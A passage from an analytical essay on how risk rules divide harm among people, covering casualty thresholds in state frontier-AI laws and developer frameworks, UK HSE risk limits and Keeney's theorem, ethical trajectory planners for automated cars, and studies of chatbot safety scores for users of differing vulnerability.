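The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. The audits start in 2028 and examine whether the developer has met its duties under the law, so the same threshold applies to them.

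OpenAI sets very different thresholds in two documents. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the figures in it are close to California's. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, reserves the term "severe harm" for far larger harms.

| | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
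| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not specified |

The threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions only fatalities, so 60 serious injuries with no deaths would cross California's threshold but not that one. The difference may have little effect, because the framework also commits OpenAI to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them. The two OpenAI documents differ much more from each other. An accident that kills 60 people is catastrophic under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but well short of severe under the other document. OpenAI acknowledges that the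 definitions may differ, and says the higher bar helps give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, the same range as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind (2025) uses words instead of numbers for one of its thresholds, which covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs and cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

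### Harms below the line

The statutory threshold depends on how many people are harmed, not on who they are. An attack that would kill 51 nursing home residents gives the same $N$ as one that would kill 51 guests at a yacht club, so swapping one group for the other leaves $T$ unchanged, as law invariance across people would require.

A very high risk to a few people also fails to meet the definition. If a model escaped its developer's control and was certain to kill ten identified hospital patients, this would not be a catastrophic risk, because the number of victims would not exceed 50. A small but material chance of killing 60 strangers would be one. The insulin deployments described earlier would all fall outside the definition, even the one that might kill 1,000 patients at once, because a dosing error is not on the list of incidents.

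The state laws partly cover harm to small numbers of people, but only after it happens. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. They have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The harm to the ten patients would therefore appear in an incident report, although no one had to assess the danger to them beforehand.

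California's reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to state who suffered the harm. From 2027, the state will publish an "anonymized and aggregated" yearly summary, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which kinds of people they affected.

The "single incident" requirement excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model contributes to 200 deaths a year, separately and in different towns, no single death comes near the threshold. Fraud is harder to classify. Suppose a model running without supervision cheats 600,000 people out of $2,000 each in separate phone calls. The $1.2 billion total exceeds the damage threshold only if the calls count as one incident. None of the three statutes defines "incident", so a regulator or a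 court would have to decide.

Even when the incident is plainly a single one, dollars are a poor guide to how much people suffer. Compare two thefts:

- The first takes $1,000 each from 900,000 people who own $20,000. The total is $900 million, below the threshold.
- The second takes $1.1 million each from 1,000 people who own $200 million. The total is $1.1 billion, above it.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, the first theft lowers each victim's well-being by about 0.051 units and the second by about 0.0055. The total losses are roughly 46,000 units and 5.5 units. The first theft does more than 8,000 times as much damage to well-being, yet only the second counts as catastrophic. The logarithm still understates the harm if a victim misses a rent payment and loses a home.

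California and New York exclude one kind of loss, a fall in the value of equity, from property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill has the same clause. Because richer households own most shares, the exception mainly leaves out their losses, but it does not bring the first theft, with its 900,000 victims, above the damage threshold.

### Separate limits for individuals and for society

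Older safety regulation also singles out large accidents, but it pairs that concern with a limit on what any one person may face. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial hazards, set out its figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its limits for a person's yearly risk of death are:

| | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
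| Unacceptable for members of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

A risk between the upper and lower figures is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE applies the limits to hypothetical people in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. A high risk to the family living beside the plant therefore counts even if the average risk across the town is low.

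HSE also has a criterion for societal risk. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if a single industrial activity would cause one more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on the risks that society had been prepared to tolerate around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of victims, perhaps by coincidence, but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material" instead of setting a frequency.

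Analysts display societal risk on an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency $F(N)$ of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. Adding up $F(1)$, $F(2)$, $F(3)$ and so on gives the expected number of deaths per year, so the curve retains information that the expected number loses. A regulator can draw a limit line across the same graph. One common choice passes through HSE's point and lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the deaths:

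$$F(N) = \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

This criterion allows accidents with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations, $F(N) = 0.001/N^2$, is much stricter about large accidents because each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted frequency a hundredfold.

A risk can exceed either the individual or the societal limit without exceeding the other. Suppose four people live next to a chemical store, and each has a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of dying in an explosion that could kill only them. Their risk is five times the limit for members of the public, but an accident with 50 deaths is impossible. Now suppose that once in 2,000 years a gas leak would kill 60 of the 6,000 people living around a plant, depending on the wind. If all 6,000 are equally exposed, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, well within the individual limit, but the plant fails the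 societal one. A rule modelled on SB 53 would cover the gas leak but not the explosion.

HSE's two limits still leave out much of what earlier sections discussed. A yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 is within the individual limit whether the person exposed is rich or poor, healthy or already ill. The limits also apply to one activity at a time, so a family living near several plants can face a combined risk that no single operator has to justify.

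### Keeney's theorem

Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a formula scoring each policy by the number of people it could kill cannot favor both an even spread of independent risks and the avoidance of large accidents. A regulator who wants both therefore cannot replace two limits with one such formula.

Two people are enough to see why. Let their risks of death be $p$ and $q$, independent of each other, and suppose a policy makes the risks more equal while keeping their sum the same. The chance that both people die is $pq$, which rises by some amount $\delta$. The chance that neither dies is

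$$(1-p)(1-q) = 1 - (p+q) + pq,$$

which rises by the same $\delta$. The chance that exactly one dies must therefore fall by $2\delta$. For example, if risks of 100% and 0% become 50% each, one certain death gives way to a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two.

Let $v(k)$ be how bad society considers $k$ deaths, and suppose $k$ other people are certain to die anyway. The more equal policy is better only if

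$$v(k) + v(k+2) < 2\,v(k+1).$$

If this holds for every $k$, each further death counts for less than the one before. This contradicts a special aversion to large accidents, which implies that each further death counts for more as the toll rises.

The variance of the number of deaths shows the same conflict for a population of any size. For independent risks $p_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

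When the expected number of deaths is fixed, the first sum is fixed too. The second sum is smallest when everyone has the same risk, so equal risks produce the greatest variance.

This matters for a casualty threshold. Suppose, ignoring injuries, that a terrorist with a model's help could release a poison either in a closed building, where it would certainly kill all 50 people inside, or over a district of 50,000, where each resident would have an independent 0.1% risk of death.

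| | Closed building | District |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 50 | 50 |
| Highest individual risk | 100% | 0.1% |
| Variance of the number of deaths | 0 | 49.95 |
| Chance that more than 50 people die | 0 | 46% |

Only the attack on the district can cross California's threshold, even though the attack on the building is certain to kill everyone inside. But if the building held 60 people and the district 60,000, the attack on the building would be certain to cross the threshold, while the attack on the district would cross it about 89% of the time. Spreading risk over more people can therefore make an attack more or less likely to cross a fixed threshold, depending on whether the expected toll is just under or just over it.

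A regulator can avoid Keeney's conflict by dropping one of its premises. One premise is that scores depend only on the death toll, but HSE also considers individual risk by setting separate limits. Another is that risks are independent. If a lottery picks a fixed number of victims instead, everyone has the same chance of dying and the toll doesn't vary. Nobody can arrange deaths this way for ordinary hazards, though, and a planner who moves danger away from a few heavily exposed people may well make the total less predictable.

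### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

HSE's societal criterion attaches a probability to a number of deaths. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined whether AI developers should do the same. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. For instance, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than some number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would make it too dangerous without further safeguards.

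They found risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also thought regulators, rather than companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

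Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts think ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that detailed laboratory guidance from the model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, so the company makes the ability to give such guidance a capability threshold and tests for it. But the analysts are guessing at the number of groups, and if only one would try, the same model would just meet the limit.

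Since 2024, developers and legislatures have made more progress on capability thresholds than on probability thresholds. Companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. All three state laws define how severe a catastrophe must be but leave each large developer to choose its own thresholds for when a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". None specifies an acceptable probability, so regulators have settled only part of what Koessler and her colleagues hoped they would.

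OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly defines its risk tiers by what a model can do, although the company also estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it has sometimes taken the cautious approach of treating the model as if it had.

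OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows a threshold of this kind in use. In September 2026, the company concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic also began with capability levels. GovAI recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports and their external review.

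Capability thresholds do not show who would be hurt, since they concern what a model can do to anyone. A risk threshold could partly do so if a regulator limited the increase in the most exposed person's risk of death, as HSE does, as well as the chance of a disaster. That would require estimates for particular people, and analysts already struggle to estimate the chance of one attack.

### Other laws, and disasters that reach everyone

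Legislators can answer that a law about catastrophes is meant to leave smaller harms to other laws. SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other law, so a developer who complies with SB 53 still has to obey the rest. New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill have equivalent sections. Someone injured by an AI system may still be able to sue for negligence, and a lender that uses a model to turn away Black applicants still breaks discrimination law.

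States have been adding laws about particular uses of AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same season as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *General Business Law* has a separate article on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. ZwillGen (2025) describes other state bills on mental health treatment and automated decisions. If SB 53 is seen as one law among many, meant to cover catastrophes while others address smaller harms, then criticizing it for overlooking ten deaths is misplaced.

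Casualty thresholds also suit the limited information available in advance. A developer assessing whether a model might help someone make a pathogen doesn't know who the victims would be, and a fixed number of casualties gives companies and courts the same starting point. Asking developers to estimate the income or health of people in a hypothetical attack could produce figures that nobody can check.

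Distribution would matter even less in a disaster that struck nearly everyone. If an event with probability $x$ would kill the whole population and there were no other danger, every person's risk would be $x$. The average risk, the highest individual risk and the expected shortfall across people would all equal $x$. Adding a measure of inequality would therefore change little for an assessor worried mainly about human extinction.

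The statutory threshold is far below extinction. Fifty-one people, the fewest that would meet the definition of a catastrophe, are about one in 770,000 Californians, so almost everybody could escape. Even the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would leave most of a large city alive. A pathogen that infected everyone would still tend to kill more of those who were old, ill or unable to reach a hospital. The victims could differ sharply from the survivors in a wide range of disasters between a local accident and extinction.

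The appeal to other laws also depends on what those laws cover. A clause that preserves existing duties creates no new ones, so it does not help a person whose harm no statute or court recognizes. Local governments have limited room to fill such gaps. California blocks new city and county rules only where they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further, with an act that Davis Wright Tremaine reads as barring cities and other local governments from regulating AI. On that reading, Chicago could not pass its own AI rule to address a harm to a small group that the state's other laws miss.

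## Dividing risk among road users in automated driving

Casualty thresholds concern rare disasters, but an automated car shifts small risks from one person to another throughout an ordinary journey. Suppose it is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the danger to the cyclist, while moving left increases it for the car's passengers. The software that picks the car's position therefore divides risk among road users, whether or not its designers meant it to.

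A European Commission expert group published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles in 2020. It asked developers to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users, manage risk according to shared ethical principles and encourage a culture of responsibility. It also treated dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit as an extreme case of managing risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned these ideas into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

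### Estimating each road user's risk

Several times a second, the planner generates many possible trajectories (paths with speeds) for the next few seconds. A neural network predicts the most likely positions of the other road users, with a spread of probabilities around each position. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability $p$ of a collision for each trajectory and each road user.

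It then estimates the harm $H$ to each party on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. When A and B collide, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\, v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A+m_B},$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on both speeds and on the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 47 km/h and the car's by 3 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues convert these changes into harm using US crash reports, with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and people without that protection.

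Age, sex and other personal characteristics are deliberately left out of the risk calculation. A frail 85-year-old pedestrian therefore counts the same as a healthy 25-year-old, although the same impact would probably injure the older person more. The number of people in a vehicle is also left out, so a full bus counts as one road user.

A road user's risk from a trajectory is the highest value of $p \times H$ at any moment along it. This is an expected harm, so it depends on the severity of the harm as well as its probability.

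The planner next sets aside any trajectory whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. In an example from Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a car follows a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. The car overtakes if there is no limit, but stays behind the scooter if the limit is one in ten million. Unlike the limits on individual risk in industrial regulation, this limit stops applying when no trajectory can meet it. The planner then considers every trajectory again, ignoring speed and comfort.

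### Four terms in one score

To compare the remaining trajectories, the planner adds costs for delay and discomfort to a risk cost, and selects the trajectory with the lowest total. For $n$ road users with risks $R_i$, the risk cost in Geisslinger's thesis is

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i.$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users.
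- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it closer in size to the other terms.
- $r_i$ is a road user's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1.

The 2022 preprint prints the last term as $w_B J_B$, which would cancel the average, but its text makes clear that the term should reduce the weight on the risks of responsible road users. The preprint also omits the division by $n$. Without it, if there were three road users and one had a responsibility of 0.5, that person's risk would have a net weight of ⅓ − ½ = −⅙, so a trajectory would score better if it put them at more risk. With the division, the weight is ⅓ − ⅙ = ⅙.

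Suppose nobody is responsible, the greatest possible harm is the same either way, and the planner has two trajectories to choose from:

| | Risks of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.01 | Risks of 0.05 for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average difference | 0.06 | 0 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Minimizing average risk alone selects the trajectory with unequal risks. The equal trajectory is selected once the weight on differences in risk exceeds one sixth of the weight on the average, as it does when the two weights are equal.

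A serious drawback of equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their first simulations, is that they can favour raising one person's risk even when this helps nobody. For example, if the risks are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05, raising the first to 0.05 lowers the sum from 0.063 to 0.05. Monotonic worst-group measures avoid this levelling down. When nobody is responsible, the planner also avoids it if the weight on differences is at most half the weight on the average.

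The term for the greatest harm has a different weakness, because it ignores probability. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option is certain to injure two people, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5. The second gives each person a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The term favors the first option because its greatest harm is 0.6 rather than 1, even though its expected total harm is higher, at 1.1 against 1.0.

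All these comparisons cover only collisions with the automated car. The planner does not add up the risks that other drivers impose, so a cyclist gets no extra priority when four other drivers are also crowding them.

### Who was hurt in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. Some scenarios are deliberately dangerous, so the results do not predict crash rates on real roads. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions, counting the greatest possible harm to one road user as 1. "Vulnerable" covers unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

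| What the risk cost includes | Own car | Other motorists | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Weighted combination | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

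The combination weighted the average at 0.53, differences at 0.12 and the greatest harm at 0.35. Compared with a planner that minimized only its own risk, it cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half. Harm to the automated car rose by 0.51 and harm to other motorists by 1.07, so people who had not chosen to ride in an automated car bore most of the increase, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

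Nearly all of the protection for vulnerable road users came from counting other people's risk. The plain average alone reduced harm to them from 3.41 to 1.58, and adding the other two terms reduced it by only another 0.08. This further reduction is less than a tenth of one worst-case injury across 2,000 scenarios, too little to show that those terms helped. A planner that minimized only differences in risk between road users protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was 36% higher than with the average. Minimizing only the greatest possible harm, which is meant to give priority to the worst off, left vulnerable road users with more than three times as much harm as the average did.

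Adding an acceptable-risk limit of one in 100,000 to the combination reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the other road users, who follow fixed paths and do not brake for a car that slows down or stops. For the same reason, the simulations could not test the responsibility term. The limit hardly changed how harm was divided among the three groups.

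In any one scenario, the selfish and combined planners chose nearly identical paths. An auditor could not tell which planner a car was using by watching a single journey, and would need either the code or the results of very many journeys.

### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner by trial and error instead of programming it to compare trajectories. The planner uses the same terms for average risk, differences and greatest harm, but no reduction for responsibility. Training imposed a limit on its total risk cost. They trained it on 1,300 real traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

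| Average risk in the test scenes | Own car | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Own risk only, strictest limit | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk, strictest limit | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Own risk only, loosest limit | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Everyone's risk, loosest limit | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the car safer. That was true under the strictest limit and a middle one, but under the loosest limit the selfish version was safer for its own passengers. The differences are also small compared with the variation within the results, where the figure of 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074. The table groups everyone outside the car together, so a fall in their average risk could hide a rise for cyclists. In one scene, though, the planner stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the version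 with no risk cost tried to overtake.

An automated car can be safe by its own estimate and still put someone else at risk. If it passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it can locate both vehicles precisely, but the other driver cannot. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users, one from each party's perspective. The risk from the other party's perspective includes the car's estimate of how well that party can predict the car's movements.

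A study compared three planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios of T-junctions, merging lanes and a highway. One minimized the car's own risk, one minimized the risk to other road users, and one minimized the average of the two. Compared with minimizing only the car's own risk, minimizing the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that minimized only the risk to others performed worst overall, because it put its own car at much greater risk without consistently lowering the risk to others much further.

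Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at a low, moderate or high level, because models that estimate it are still rudimentary. They also criticize the 2022 planner for ignoring differences between the two sides of a collision. That planner does ignore differences in uncertainty, but it accounts for differences in severity, since its harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner has no penalty for inequality, so its results again suggest that counting everyone's risk matters more than penalizing differences in risk.

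### Reading crash records by type of road user

Simulated harm depends on the formula used to calculate it, so crash records are a better test of who benefits from automated driving. Li and Okhrin cite 7,522 pedestrian deaths in the US in 2022, which shows how much is at stake for people outside cars. Geisslinger points out that if automated cars favor their passengers, crash records might show their collisions with trucks falling faster than other kinds of crashes.

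An overall reduction in crashes cannot reveal such a pattern. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has been in 128 injury crashes, over a distance in which human drivers would have had 600. In this invented example, each crash injures one type of road user:

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 500 | 100 | −80% | −84% to −76% |
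| Pedestrians | 50 | 10 | −80% | −90% to −63% |
| Cyclists | 40 | 10 | −75% | −88% to −54% |
| Motorcyclists | 10 | 8 | −20% | −65% to +58% |

The fleet could truthfully report 79% fewer injury crashes, but its record does not show whether motorcyclists are safer. The intervals account only for chance in the fleet's own crashes. Uncertainty about the human figures would widen them, especially for cyclists, because nobody records how many miles people cycle near each car. More driving would narrow the intervals, but the rarest type of crash would always take the longest to measure.

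### Who sets the weights

Manufacturers have a reason to favor their customers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimize overall risk, but preferred cars that would protect them first. If each company chose its own weights, competition could push them to favor passengers, since pedestrians can't respond by refusing to buy the car.

Geisslinger tried to find the weights with an online survey based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairly when they do not know which position they will occupy. Each of nine questions offered two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. In one example, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person no risk. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The average risk is 0.24 either way, but the individual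 risks are 0.48 and 0 under A, and 0.28 and 0.20 under B. Someone who cares most about equal risks should therefore choose B, while someone who cares most about limiting the greatest harm should choose A, where it is 0.6 instead of 1.

The simulations used weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, derived from the answers of 247 people. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the principles describe the way many people think about such choices. But most participants were men in their twenties, many of them German, and participants' preferred weights varied widely. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of conflicting views is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people which settings they could accept.

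The survey results also do not determine how much each principle affects the car's behavior. The survey questions used the unadjusted value of the greatest harm, while the planner raises that value to a power chosen by engineers. A weight of 0.35 from the survey can therefore have much more or much less influence on the road than it had in the survey.

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus among all road users, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different ones. Individual choice is hard to defend because an owner who lowers the weight on other people's risk exposes cyclists to more danger without their consent. A public authority could set minimum weights for people outside the car and let owners choose only how much extra risk to accept for themselves.

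In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) also leave the moral choice to people. They argue that a car cannot deliberate about ethics, and treat its software as a way to settle competing claims to safety by rules people have chosen. Their approach can represent several moral positions, such as always protecting the most vulnerable person in an unavoidable collision.

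Evans and colleagues disagree with Geisslinger and colleagues about when the question of dividing risk arises. They think that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety, for instance by leaving more room for cyclists, so claims conflict only in abnormal situations such as an unavoidable crash. But leaving a cyclist more room may mean driving closer to a truck. Although each such choice matters very little by itself, a fleet repeats it millions of times, so some people will be injured who would not have been if the cars had weighed the risks differently.

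A more basic objection is that a weighted sum may misuse the theories it draws on. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) argues that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Opposition alone is not a fatal flaw, since the weights exist to settle such conflicts. The complaint about context is harder to answer for the greatest-harm term, because Rawls was concerned with how a society's basic institutions treat its worst-off members over their lives, not with the worst injury that could happen in the next few seconds.

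### Whether fault should reduce protection

The responsibility term gives less weight to the safety of people who create danger. For each road user, the planner maps the area that they could physically and lawfully reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area because the road user would have to break a traffic rule to get there, the planner treats them as responsible. It also assigns drivers of motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility at all times, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

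Fault can reverse the choice between the two trajectories in the earlier example. With the survey's weights, the trajectory with equal risks of 0.05 scores 0.0265, slightly better than the 0.0284 for the one with unequal risks. If the person whose risk would be 0.10 is a cyclist who ran a red light, and the planner sets $r$ at 0.5, the scores become 0.0221 for the equal risks and 0.0196 for the unequal ones. The planner then chooses the unequal risks, which doubles the cyclist's risk from 0.05 to 0.10.

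Geisslinger and colleagues defend such a reduction as fair because people who follow the rules should not have to bear danger that others create. They also worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. Less protection might discourage this, and it fits the expert group's wish for a culture of responsibility. But it is harder to square with the group's wish to redress inequalities in vulnerability, because a cyclist who breaks a rule is still much easier to injure than a driver.

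Geisslinger keeps the reduction $r$ below 1 so that responsible people get less weight but are not punished. This ensures that raising a responsible person's risk always worsens the average, but it can still improve the overall score. Suppose a responsible person with an $r$ of 0.8 has a risk of 0.01, and two others have risks of 0.05. With the survey's weights, raising the responsible person's risk to 0.05 improves the score from 0.0212 to 0.0194, because it removes the differences in risk. This can happen to the person with the lowest risk whenever $r$ is above about 0.55. Applying the same reduction to the term for differences, or capping $r$, could prevent it.

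A car also has little evidence about fault. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, but the two may look the same on camera. A driver may appear to be at fault after swerving to avoid a vehicle that the automated car's sensors cannot detect. Because the planner ignores age, it cannot assign less responsibility to a five-year-old who chases a ball into the street. Neither the preprint nor the thesis specifies how much responsibility to assign for a given violation.

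Courts and insurers already assign fault after a crash, when they can hear witnesses and consider excuses. They can make a careless person pay for damage without making that person more likely to be hit. A planner that reduces someone's protection for apparent carelessness must assess fault in a fraction of a second, before any crash, and a later ruling cannot undo an injury caused by a mistake.

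## Testing language models on users of differing vulnerability

An automated car's planner estimates a separate risk for each road user. Safety tests of chatbots rarely estimate risk separately for different users, although advice that is harmless to one user can be dangerous to another.

### How a safety score leaves out the user

A typical test takes four steps. Evaluators collect a set of prompts, record the model's response to each, have a judge score every response against written criteria, and average the scores. The judge is often another language model, because people take too long to read thousands of answers. With $n$ prompts, the result is

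$$S = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(q_j, r_j),$$

where $q_j$ is a prompt, $r_j$ the response and $s$ the judge's score. Nothing in the formula refers to a person. In a loss table with a row for each user and a column for each prompt, the test would fill in one row and assume that it held for everybody.

The average also depends on who supplied the prompts. Visitors to the website LMArena see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 of these votes and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Models rank differently on different topics, so the overall ranking partly reflects what software developers want. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

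### Scoring the same answer for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety score changes when the judge knows who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, had language models turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept 48, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. None of the questions contains personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

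People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covers 14 characteristics, including income, debt, health and family situation. The highly vulnerable clients have several problems that make one another worse. The researchers kept 72 profiles.

OpenAI's o3 model rated how likely and severe any harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the answers first without a profile and then with one.

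| Average safety score | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

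For highly vulnerable users, the scores fall from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers are the same.

One profile describes Aisha, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how someone who dislikes gyms can lose weight. The answer recommends eating fewer calories than the body uses, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. It mentions a history of disordered eating only in its last line. This advice is reasonable for many adults, but following it could trigger a relapse for Aisha.

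A second case is less convincing. James earns $18,000 a year from irregular work, has $3,500 of credit card debt and asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object to the answer's first step, which is to put the money in savings. If his card charges 20% and savings earn 4%, the difference on that debt is $560 a year. But the second step is to pay off any debt charging more than about 7% or 8%. James is worse off only if he stops reading before then or the talk of T-bills and Roth IRAs puts him off, so the score depends on how likely the judge thinks that is.

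The score without a profile can also differ from the average over users. Suppose 90% of a service's users have low vulnerability, 8% medium and 2% high. GPT-5's average score for financial advice would then be 5.64, higher than the 5.04 it gets with no profile, but its score for the most vulnerable 2% would still be 3.22. Nobody knows the real shares, and three profiles per level for each theme are not a representative sample of users.

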